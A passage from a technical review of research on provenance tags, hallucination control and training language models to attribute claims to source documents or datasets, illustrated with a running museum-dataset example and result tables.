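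|---|---|---|
| Dataset | `museum websites, read by a model` | `museum websites, read by a model` |
| Record | `1 of 2 answers on page` | `1 of 2 answers on page` |
| Field | `founding_year: on page; entry_fee: not on page` | `founding_year: not on page; entry_fee: on page` |

The dataset marker can separate museum records from encyclopedia articles, for instance, but it is the same for 1974 and 1968. The record marker is also the same for both years, because each record has one extracted and one invented answer. Only the field markers distinguish the two years.

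Even if every marker in the training data is correct, a prompt can contain a false one when the student is in use. A user who wants a sourced year will put "founding_year: on page" in the prompt, but the page may not give a year. The training data has no examples of this combination, and every training answer contains a year, so the student might copy an unrelated date or guess. A source-withheld student has this problem with every unfamiliar museum. Because answers with this marker were right 98% of the time in training, the marker could also make a guess more confident.

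Tags should work better for free text, where a student can leave out claims it can't support. Dziri and colleagues trained a CTRL model with similar codes. It hallucinated much less than GPT-2 on one dataset, though it often just copied the source.

### One score for a whole sentence

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, tested tags on WikiBio, a dataset of 728,321 short biographies. Each example pairs a table of facts about a person with the first sentence of that person's Wikipedia article, and the student learns to write the sentence from the table. About 62% of the sentences contain information that is not in the table.

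Nobody had recorded which sentences these were, so Fillippova estimated a hallucination score between 0 and 1 for each example. The simpler of two methods measures the share of the sentence's words that don't occur in the table:

$$\text{hal}_{\text{overlap}} = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|},$$

where $W_y$ is the set of words in the sentence and $W_x$ is the set of words in the table. If a sentence has ten different words and seven of them are in the table, its score is 0.3.

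The other method compares two language models, one trained only on the sentences and the other on the same sentences with their tables. Both then predict each token of a training sentence from the tokens before it. A token counts as unsupported if the model with the table predicts a different token and gives the actual one a lower probability than the model without the table. The sentence's score is its share of unsupported tokens.

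For example, suppose a sentence calls someone "a French writer" and the table lists the profession but not the nationality. After "a", the model with the table gives "writer" a high probability. The model without the table spreads probability across the many words that can follow, including nationalities. "French" counts as unsupported because this model gives it a higher probability than the model with the table does.

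The two methods can disagree about statements that the source implies. For example, one sentence describes Ozren Nedoklan as a Yugoslav footballer and manager. The table has no occupation field, so the overlap score is high. But the table names football clubs and years spent as a manager, and the model-comparison score is zero.

Filippova sorted the scores into five ranges and gave each range its own tag. The student, a small network with no earlier training, received the tag at the start of its input. At test time, it always received the tag for the lowest range. People then rated its sentences for 200 new tables.

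| Model | Fluent | Faithful to the table | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tag from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tag from model comparison | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |
| Earlier model redesigned to reduce hallucination | 95% | 68% | 92% | 4.1 |

Both tags made the student much more faithful. With the model-comparison tag, the student also conveyed as much of the table as before, so the improvement didn't come just from saying less. The overlap tag may have acted partly as a request for short sentences, since outputs with it averaged 17.8 tokens, compared with 18.7 for the model-comparison tag.

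An automatic measure showed smaller gains. It scores precision (how much of the output has support) and recall (how much of the relevant content the output includes). The tags raised precision from 75.9 to 79.5 and 78.5, and lowered recall from 42.0 to 40.9 and 40.3. Filippova gives more weight to the human ratings because the automatic measure can miss paraphrases and can give credit for matching an unsupported reference sentence.

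Filippova also tried training only on the fifth of the data with the lowest overlap scores. Precision was 76.3, hardly better than with all the data and no tag, and recall fell to 37.7. This favors tagging over deletion, but without a comparison against a random fifth of the data, it is unclear how much the smaller training set affected the results.

Neither the overlap score nor a search of the page for the year would catch an invented answer drawn from the page, such as 1891, which was the building's date and not the museum's.

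### Marking individual words

A single hallucination score poorly describes a sentence that mixes supported and unsupported content. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, give the example "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist". The source table supports the name and the sport but not the birth date or nationality. A high score would teach the student to associate the supported parts with unreliable text, while a low score would teach it to associate the unsupported parts with reliable text.

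They labeled each word instead. Their software gives a noun, adjective or number a score of 1 if it appears in the table. Otherwise, the score depends on how often the word accompanies the same table entry elsewhere in the dataset. It then averages the scores within each statement so that all parts of a birth date get the same label. If the average is 0.4 or lower, the software marks the statement as unsupported.

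The software's labels matched human labels on 87.5% of the words in a sample of 300 sentences. It flagged only 59.8% of the hallucinated words, and 80.6% of the words it flagged were hallucinated.

Rebuffel and colleagues built these labels into the student's structure. The part of the network that writes the text has three branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. In training, the content and fluency branches have equal weight for a supported word, and the hallucination branch replaces the content branch for an unsupported one. After training, the developer can lower the hallucination branch's weight. The team used weights of 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency.

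On WikiBio, human judges rated 76.6% of the sentences from this student, trained with labels, as factual. A student trained after the software had deleted every word flagged as hallucinated wrote a higher share of factual sentences (86.1%) but expressed fewer table cells on average (4.07 against 4.46).

It is less clear how much word-level labels improve on a single tag. Recall on WikiBio was 46.4 with the word labels and 40.5 with Filippova's overlap tag. Rebuffel and colleagues write that they ran their own version of Filippova's method, but their figures for it nearly match the original ones. Their standard model, which had no tags, had a recall of 45.0, compared with 42.0 for Filippova's. The advantage of the word labels may therefore come from a better underlying model.

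Rebuffel and colleagues also compared the methods on ToTTo, a noisier dataset of table descriptions. Judges rated 55.9% of the word-label student's sentences as fully factual, compared with 32.4% of the single-tag student's. All the judges' percentages in this test are multiples of 1/34, which suggests that they saw only 34 sentences per model. The difference would then be 19 sentences to 11, which could be chance. The single-tag student also tended to string table entries together without forming sentences. The researchers blame a shortage of clean training examples, without which a student can't learn what the clean tag means.

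Distilled datasets such as WebInstruct often mix extracted and invented content in one answer, so a single tag for the whole record would misdescribe part of it. A dataset builder who saves each answer before and after a model expands it could find the added words by comparing the two versions. This would be more accurate than estimating afterwards which parts the source supports.

### Whether a tag changes what a model learns later

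The WikiBio students received their source as input. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) studied tags on statements that a model has to remember. They asked whether a model that has learned that one source is reliable will make more use of new statements from it.

The experiments used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a database of 4,000 famous people with six questions about each. Most of the data used a random alias in place of each person's name, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Definitions connected aliases to names, and each began with a tag, such as "qwerty" in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings, so the model could learn what they meant only from the training data.

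The training had two stages:

1. The model saw definitions and, separately, questions and answers about the aliases. With one tag, the definitions agreed with the answers. If "xyz" was Cleopatra, for example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". With the other tag, the definitions always disagreed with the answers. Each tag covered about 1,000 people.
2. The model saw only definitions, for new aliases and new people, with about 320 people for each tag. It had no questions that could confirm or contradict these definitions.

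The team then asked questions about the new aliases and counted the answers that fit the definitions. The model did better on aliases it had learned with the reliable tag. This gap was small but consistent across 20 runs, each with new random tags and aliases. The difference was larger when the team directly asked for the name behind an alias.

The model's training losses on the two kinds of definition were nearly identical, so it seems to have stored both but used one kind more when answering. Similarly, a low training loss on a museum record wouldn't show whether the student would use the year in another context.

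The more reliably the tags indicated whether a definition was correct in the first stage, the stronger the effect was. When half the definitions with each tag were correct, the model didn't distinguish between the tags.

At 95% tag reliability, the model made more use of false definitions with the reliable tag than of true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the first-stage answers contradicted the false definitions. Tagging errors are therefore a risk for dataset builders. If software wrongly marks the 1891 answer as "on page", the student may rely on it more than it would without tags.

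### Results that complicate the use of tags

The model still learned some false information from statements tagged as unreliable, although ignoring it would have helped the model predict its training answers. After the first stage, the model answered slightly fewer questions correctly about aliases with false definitions than about aliases with no definition. A tag on invented years would probably reduce their influence without removing it.

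The effect also depended on word order. It was clear when the person's name came last, as in "tag, alias, name" or "alias, tag, name". When the alias came after the name, the model performed very poorly on direct questions and the tag made no difference. This fits a known weakness, the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that "B is A". When the tag came last, it had a weak effect on questions like those in training and none on direct questions. In a museum record, the marker should therefore come before the year.

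In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined both stages into one. The two-stage result means that a gap between the reliable and unreliable tags doesn't prove that the reliable one increases learning, since the gap might exist only because the unreliable one reduces it.

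The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier. It weakened when each training step used more examples and almost vanished when each step used nearly the whole dataset, but the model's general performance also fell.

A student that relies more on reliable statements may not be able to tell a user which statements those were. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations during question answering to predict which tag had accompanied an alias. The probes failed with the order "tag, alias, name" and succeeded with "alias, tag, name", probably because the tag directly follows the alias in the second order, so the model learns to predict the tag from the alias.

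If this carries over to museum records, "lace museum, not on page, 1968" could leave a more readable trace of the year's origin than "not on page, lace museum, 1968". A source-withheld student needs such a trace to hold different levels of confidence in extracted and invented years. But the experiment did not measure stated confidence or calibration.

The questions in the first stage also showed the model which definitions were correct, so it could learn what the tags meant. But the museum dataset has only one year per museum and nothing that confirms 1974 or contradicts 1968. A builder could give its markers a meaning by adding other texts that cover some of the museums and agree with the copied years but often disagree with the invented ones.

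Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a version in which each definition appeared in the prompt with its question. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others, and did the same with new aliases. Tags on documents in a prompt may therefore be easier for a model to use than tags on facts learned in training.

### Tags and limited memory

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, usually on web text of uneven quality. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used made-up biographies, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer, to measure how much knowledge a model stores from such a mixture. They calculated the bits of knowledge stored per parameter from the model's accuracy. When trained on the biographies alone, models that saw each fact 100 times stored at least 1 bit per parameter at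 their best, and those that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2.

In the next experiment, useful biographies made up one eighth of the training text. The rest was "junk" about 100 million other people, so many that each appeared less than once on average. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk.

Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography reduced this loss to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 repetitions of each useful fact, the model stored as much as it had with 100 repetitions and no junk. Without the token, it stored only a third of that amount at 300 repetitions.

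Junk in this experiment meant facts that the model saw too rarely to learn. The junk biographies were no less accurate than the useful ones. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did no harm even without a tag. The experiment shows that a tag can help a model use its limited memory for learnable text, which is different from teaching it to treat guesses as less reliable. In the museum dataset, invented years appear as often as copied ones, so the student can learn both equally easily.

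### Web addresses as tags

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a page's web address could serve as a tag in real training. Gao, Wettig and colleagues tried this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), using a 1.6-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of web text. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its site's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org". The last 10% had no addresses, so that the model could work without them. The training loss excluded the addresses, so the model was not trained to generate them.

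The model trained with addresses averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. An ordinary model took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. These results come from single runs, but addresses also helped in models of other sizes and with two other sets of web text.

The address didn't have to be meaningful. When Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. With only the ending, such as "org", it was 56.2%. The tags therefore seem to work mainly by showing which documents belong together. The model might learn which groups deserve more attention, but the team also suggests that it might organize its knowledge better without judging the groups' quality.

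Starting the prompt with a web address could also steer the model's answers. On a set of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Using the trivia site's address is similar to requesting a reliable source, but it may also signal that questions with short, correct answers will follow.

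The final phase without addresses was essential, because a model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% when tested without them. A student trained only on examples with provenance tags could likewise do badly when a user leaves the tag out.

### Where the studies disagree

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of tag using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They tagged 90% of the documents and mixed them with the untagged ones throughout training. The tags included full web addresses and a quality score from software that rates a page's educational value.

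In the first study, only the web address helped. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same set-up, found that quality scores can also help if they are precise enough. The first study had rounded the scores to whole numbers, which left only three levels because the dataset excludes low-scoring pages. The follow-up kept one decimal place. The table gives average results on nine tests, using prompts with five worked examples and no tag.

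| Tag in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Web address, first study | 47.8% |
| Web address, follow-up | 47.7% |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score with one decimal place | 47.3% |
| Web address and three-level quality score | 46.1% |
| Site address for 90% of training, then none | 46.7% |

The last row shows the method of Gao and colleagues, which brought no improvement here. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in data, models or testing software could explain this. The score differences in the table are also small. The follow-up averaged each successful method's score over three runs but doesn't describe the untagged model's score as an average, so gains of half a point may be partly due to chance.

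Combining two useful tags, the web address and the more precise quality score, made the model learn faster at first, but it ended at about the level of the untagged model. A builder who wants to record the source document, the teacher's name and the level of support in one marker should check that it works at least as well as a marker for the level of support alone.

The quality scores also don't measure truth. A clear, well-organized page can score high on educational value and still give a wrong founding year. Better results from quality tags are therefore little evidence of whether a student would learn to doubt unsupported statements.

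### When tags make a model worse

In the first study by Fan and colleagues, web addresses helped when the prompt included five worked examples, but had almost no effect without examples (46.9% against 46.7%). Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues offer an explanation in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). They trained models on sequences of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Only half the training sequences had tags, which revealed some or all of those choices.

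They then gave the models the start of a sequence, without tags, and checked whether the completed sequence was grammatical.

| Choices revealed by tags in training | 5 symbols in prompt | 10 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Three of five | 7.2% | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 82.4% |

With short prompts, the models trained with detailed tags failed almost completely. Probes showed that they couldn't identify the grammar from five symbols, while the model trained without tags did better. With longer prompts, most of the difference disappeared, and models trained with some tags could do slightly better. The tags had apparently given the models information they would otherwise have learned to infer from the sequence.

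A source-visible museum student could have the same problem. If a marker always reveals whether the page gives a founding year, training puts less pressure on the student to learn to check the page. It might then be worse at detecting a missing year when a user leaves out the marker. Leaving markers off some training records may not prevent this, since half of the sequences in this experiment had none.

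All these pretraining studies mainly measure knowledge, accuracy or the speed of learning. Higuchi and colleagues also examined calibration errors and report that these errors support their finding that tags improve next-symbol predictions only when the model has the tags at test time. But the symbols were artificial, and none of the studies tests whether a model is less confident in claims from weaker sources than in claims from better ones.

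### A dataset that records its source articles

*SYNTH* (2025) is a public dataset of questions, reasoning and answers that specialized models wrote from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles, which volunteer editors had selected as essential. Its developers identify and republish these "seed" articles and name the models that wrote the new text. They used fewer than 200 billion tokens of the dataset to train two small models, with 321 million and 56 million parameters.

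The dataset has memorization tasks, which suit source-withheld students, and retrieval tasks with up to ten sources, which suit source-visible students. Researchers could use the two sets of tasks to compare both kinds of training directly on similar material.

The developers write that readers can trace every factual claim back to an encyclopedia. Naming the seed article lets readers check a claim, but it doesn't mean anyone has checked it. If a generating model adds a date that the article lacks, the record still names the correct seed article. In the museum example, saving the web address of each museum's page would let a builder find the 300 invented years later, but it wouldn't mark them as invented.

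The models that generated SYNTH's reasoning had privileged context, such as the encyclopedia text or the final answer to a mathematics problem, but wrote as if they didn't know the answer. Any word or symbol marking confidence in this reasoning would reflect how much doubt the generating model simulated. It would match the student's own uncertainty only by chance, unless the developers had tested the student and adjusted the markers.

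The announcement of SYNTH reports good results for the two models on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and retrieval. It doesn't compare training with and without source information or signs of confidence, so the scores can't show whether either affects calibration. The developers list controlled experiments on memorization as future work.

### Knowing who wrote a text

Builders who inherit a dataset without provenance records might try to infer its sources from the text. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (October 2026), Armstrong examined how well this works and whether it helps them choose training data.

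Armstrong trained software to identify which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk. Its accuracy was 98.7% on the original passages, 53.1% after another model paraphrased them, and 29.0% after they were rewritten in the style of company reports. Random guessing would give about 14%. Models also rewrote the answers in WebInstruct, so recording each answer's origin during the rewriting is safer than trying to recover it later.

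The software could still tell model-written text from human text almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. But the model-written texts were summaries and the human texts were extracts from longer reports, which may have made the task easier.

For the second question, Armstrong had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write 160 passages, kept half of them, and trained the model on that half. Armstrong repeated this process three times and used three different rules to choose which passages to keep. One rule kept the passages that the authorship software linked least confidently to any one known source. Another kept the passages that were most predictable to a separate language model. The third chose passages at random.

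Armstrong measured the damage from this repeated training by the model's perplexity on 200 human-written paragraphs, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Perplexity rose by an average of 7.37 points per round with the authorship rule, 7.54 with the predictability rule and 7.39 with random selection. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, although fewer than half of the passages selected by each rule were also selected by the other.

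This doesn't show that the rules are equally good. There were only five runs for each of the two main rules, and the 95% confidence interval allows a difference of about one point per round in either direction. The authorship rule was also an odd test of provenance, because the same model had written every candidate passage and that model wasn't among the seven the software had learned to recognize. The rule therefore selected passages by how closely they resembled other models' writing.

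Armstrong is right on the narrower point that accurately identifying a text's author doesn't establish that the text is good to train on. Authorship is also the wrong kind of provenance for a builder worried about invented answers. One teacher wrote all 1,000 museum records, so even a perfect authorship detector would give 1974 and 1968 the same label.

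## Experiments with training models to name their sources

The tags in the previous section go into a model's input, so someone has to supply the right one with every new question. Attribution training instead teaches the model to state a claim's source along with the claim. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods "prior-based" because developers build in the source markers beforehand, and uses "posterior-based" for methods that infer a source from a finished model.

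Researchers have trained models to state whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory, which training document supports it, and which dataset shaped it. These would be the correct outputs for the two museums:

| What the student names | Clock museum, 1974 | Lace museum, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or memory (source-visible student) | The page | Memory |
| Supporting training document (source-withheld student) | The clock museum's page | None |
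| Dataset | Museum records | Museum records |

The dataset's name is the same for both years. "Memory" is more useful, but it covers both years the student knows and years it makes up.

### Two answers to every question

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, to give two answers in one output. The contextual answer should come from the passage in the prompt and the parametric answer from memory. The team started with Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages that answer them, then made more training examples by changing the passages:

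- **Counterfactual examples.** Software replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same type. If a passage about Ukraine's borders now names Brazil, the contextual answer is "Brazil" and the parametric answer is still "Ukraine".
- **Unanswerable examples.** The passage is empty or about something else. The contextual answer is "unanswerable" and the parametric answer is still "Ukraine".

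After training on all the examples, the model gave a contextual answer that matched the altered passage 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an ordinary model that gives one answer. On unaltered passages, its accuracy was 78.1%, about one percentage point lower than the ordinary model's. It also recognized 99.5% of unrelated passages as not containing an answer. A model trained without the counterfactual examples recognized only 35.6%. When it failed, it gave the same answer twice, often by repeating its answer from memory as the contextual answer.

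The parametric answer was less trustworthy. If it came only from memory, its accuracy would not depend on the passage, but it did:

| Passage in the prompt | Accuracy of the parametric answer |
|---|---|
| Original, containing the right answer | 74.9% |
| Altered to contain a wrong answer | 44.7% |
| Empty | 31.1% |
| Unrelated | 30.2% |

The model had apparently learned to take "parametric" answers from the passage when it could. Even an altered passage may contain hints about the original answer.

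The training targets also encouraged guessing. The parametric target was always the dataset's answer, whether or not T5 had learned it before fine-tuning, so recalled facts and guesses had the same label, as copied and invented years do in the museum dataset. With an empty passage, the model answered 31.1% of all questions correctly, but only 7.4% of those whose answers had not appeared in the training data. It therefore probably learned many of its correct "memory" answers during fine-tuning.

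*DisentQA*'s unanswerable examples use unrelated passages, which Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge is a simple test. The lace museum's page is harder because it describes the right museum but gives no founding year. *Understanding QA generation* (2026) used similar training in Bangla and found the same imbalance. On altered passages, one model scored 0.87 for similarity to the expected contextual answer and 0.23 for the parametric one.

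### Confidence in recalled claims

*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two Llama 3.1 models trained to support each answer with references. A reference is either an extract from the documents in the prompt or a passage the model recites from memory, followed by a confidence score. The score could help separate recalled facts from guesses.

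GPT-4o, a stronger model than the student, wrote the 1,000 training examples, but the recited knowledge in them came from the student. For each question, the team had the student write several passages from memory and set the confidence target to the share of passages that contained the correct answer. This target is similar to the success-rate target of Zhang and colleagues. The team also checked GPT-4o's responses and regenerated any with a wrong answer or a reference that didn't support the text.

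The calibration results cover only the recited references, each counted as correct if every fact in it was true. Training lowered the expected calibration error in five of six comparisons with the same models prompted to use this format. In those five, the error fell by 0.02 or 0.03, to between 0.09 and 0.11. In the sixth, it rose from 0.10 to 0.13. Some of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs, so the examples in the prompt may account for most of the good calibration.

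This experiment comes unusually close to measuring calibration separately for each origin, but it depends on the model labeling the origin correctly. Shen and colleagues found that models sometimes rewrote a document from the prompt and presented it as their own knowledge. They tested for this with questions that the documents answered but the student couldn't answer alone. On average, 14.3% of the 8-billion-parameter model's "memory" references contained the answer before training, and 5.4% did after. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the share barely fell, from 11.1% to 10.5%. The trained 8-billion-parameter model gave these mislabeled references an average confidence of about 91%.

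### What a report about an answer can be based on

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines two errors a model can make when listing what it relied on. An omission leaves out information that influenced the answer, as Shen and colleagues' models did when they presented information from a document as memory. A false attribution lists information that had no influence. A model that lists everything, lists nothing or chooses at random scores 0.50 on the paper's measure, so a model can't do well by always citing the page.

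A model can correctly report the source of an answer without any record of how it produced that answer. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) considers three ways a model might identify the source: rereading the document, comparing the answer with what it knows, or using traces left in its internal state when it answered. Rereading is enough in the lace museum example, because 1968 isn't in the document.

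When the page gives a year that the model also knows, rereading can't show whether the model took the year from the page or from memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that existing methods for tracing answers to the prompt were all near chance at telling the two sources apart when they overlapped. Probes of hidden states like those of Brink and colleagues may do better. The overlap doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a claim has support, since the page supports the year either way.

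### Citing a training document

A student model that answers without seeing the source text has to learn during training which document each fact came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn this, using TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 100,000 artificial documents.

Each document contains facts about two to four made-up people, and no fact appears in more than one document. A document's identifier combines the first three letters of each person's last name, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". The model first trained on all the documents with their identifiers. It then trained on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the correct identifier. The test questions were about the other half, which the model had seen with their identifiers but had never practiced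 citing.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model rarely cited the right document in the test. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that it had linked the identifier to the whole document and not to individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 80.9% after training without identifiers. It cited the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers, so it gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of all the questions.

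Repeating the identifier within each document increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative that added less text was to put the identifier only at the end of each document and train the model to recite the rest of the document between its answer and the identifier. This also worked reasonably well, though it made every answer longer. The model also needed to be trained on several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Without these copies, it learned the facts but was much worse at citing their source.

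The model used more than last names to choose which document to cite. When two questions were about people with the same last name, the ten identifiers it rated most likely for each hardly overlapped. With random eight-digit identifiers, it still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers.

The 47.3% figure excludes citations for wrong answers. In the test, the software forced the model to follow every answer with the identifier of a real training document. The model therefore cited a real document even when its answer was wrong, and it had no way to indicate that it had no source.

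### Citing real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from artificial facts to Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, plus fictional documents that no model could have seen. They used titles as identifiers and again allowed only real titles.

The main method, active indexing, adds practice in recalling what a named document says and in citing the documents behind a statement. Language models wrote the practice material, which includes questions about the contents of a named document and answers that combine several documents and cite each one. The table shows citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim or match the expected document, for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and for GPT-4.1.

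| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in citing only | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Title at the end of each passage | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 20.5% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Active indexing | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4.1, with three examples in the prompt | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not reported |

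Repeating the identifier had worked on artificial documents but helped little with real ones. Active indexing did far better, but at least two thirds of its citations still failed the test. The true failure rate may be somewhat lower for the papers and fictional documents, because a citation counted as correct only if it matched the one expected document.

GPT-4.1's scores of zero are hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues couldn't restrict it to the list of real titles. A language model had also made up titles for some of the web pages, and GPT-4.1 could not have known those. GPT-4.1's answers about scientific papers scored 93.0% for accuracy, although the same model was also the grader. The Wikipedia scores may overstate how well models name their sources, because an article's title is often the name of the thing in the question.

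To test whether active indexing relied on such guesses, the team trained a model on the fictional documents alone. Its precision was 55.9% when the right title closely resembled the question and answer. Precision was still 40.0% when hundreds of other titles typically resembled them more, so the model had learned real links between facts and documents.

Memorizing a document's title isn't enough for a model to name it as the source of an answer. In another test, after repeated training with titles at the end of passages, a model could name 74.6% of documents when given their full text, but only 6.0% when given a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

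Active indexing increased the training text about eightfold, from 390 million tokens, but it lets the model answer without searching. A system that looks up documents first needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question. With good search results, however, looking up documents gave better citations than memory did, and combining the two generally worked best.

### Naming a dataset

A model can also learn to name the dataset behind its behavior, which would help developers find the cause of a fault. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, gave each dataset a tag, a new token added to the model's vocabulary. They trained the model on each example twice, once in the normal way and once with a special debug token before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. For prompt $x$, answer $y$ and dataset $s$, the loss is

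$$-\log q(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta \log q(y, z_s \mid d, x),$$

where $d$ is the debug token, $z_s$ is the tag and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second part. Users see ordinary answers, while a developer who adds the debug token also sees a tag. With further training, the developer can put a dataset's tag in the prompt to make the model refuse questions of that kind.

The team trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets covering fictional authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous scientific knowledge. It compared the models' source tags on held-out questions with the results of outside methods that sort answers by dataset.

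| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own tag | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Sentence similarity | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Word overlap | 94.4% | 94.2% |

Simple word overlap was nearly as accurate as the tags, so the five datasets must be easy to tell apart. The separate classifier was slightly more accurate than the tags, although it had no information about how the model had produced its answers. The model may therefore just be recognizing the type of question, so high accuracy here doesn't show that it can trace its own behavior.

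Mo and colleagues tried to rule this out. They turned two datasets into multiple-choice tests in which the model answers with only a letter. The model's tags stayed accurate, and the outside methods did much worse. But the model could still use the full question, while the outside methods apparently had only the letter. In another test, they wrote 576 new questions about the fictional authors, and both models tagged every one correctly. The same tag was correct for all of them, so recognizing the topic would have been enough.

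Finer tags also worked, including 199 tags for individual authors. Someone building the museum dataset could tag copied and invented years differently if they knew which were which. A source-visible student could learn to choose the right tag by checking the page. If nothing in the question helped, the best a source-withheld student could do is give every unfamiliar museum a 70% chance of "copied".

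Mo and colleagues tested the models on questions that combine facts from two sources, each with its own tag. They sampled ten outputs per question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared somewhere among them, even if wrong tags appeared too. The models succeeded on 99.6% and 99.8% of questions, but their answers were right only 30.1% and 21.3% of the time.

### Invented citations

A model can name a correct source for a wrong answer, and it may also name a source that is wrong or doesn't exist. The imitation argument applies to citations too. A teacher that has read the clock museum's page can cite it, but a student trained without seeing the page learns only the form of the citation and has to fill in the details from memory.

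Ordinary language models often cite sources incorrectly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 13 models hallucinated between 14% and 95% of their citations, depending on the model. It distinguishes invented papers from real papers cited with wrong details, such as the authors or year. In a set of 100 hallucinated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, 66 were completely fabricated, and all 100 had several wrong details.

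According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), invented references are correctly formatted, suit the text around them and look almost exactly like real ones until someone looks them up. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300, most from 2025, with at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist. Language models probably caused the increase, though people also make mistakes in references.

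Distillation can pass on invented citations. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, describes a method called FARD, which trains a student to imitate a teacher's reasoning, including its citations. If the teacher cites a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support its claim, the student learns from that citation too. The models that wrote practice examples with citations for *Cite Pretrain* used invalid titles in about 5% of them. Huang and colleagues filtered these out, but checking titles can't detect a real document cited for a claim it doesn't support.

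Allowing only real identifiers prevents a model from inventing a document but still lets it cite the wrong one. Such errors could be harder to find than made-up titles, which a quick search would expose.

### Support and resemblance

A cited document can be real and on the right topic but lack the fact it is cited for. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a benchmark around such documents. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then further trained nine open-weight models on them. They also made "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and style but remove or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. The lace museum's page is a naturally occurring anti-document for the question about its founding year.

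In this benchmark, a separate program, rather than the model, looks for the sources of a model's answer. It receives the answer, sometimes with the question, and ranks the documents by how likely they are to support the answer. It succeeds if the original article or a version with the same facts is among the first ten. The team tested plain questions and four kinds of rewording that make it harder to match documents by their words.

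| Form of the question | Best of 11 text-matching methods | Text matching plus the model's internal signals | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
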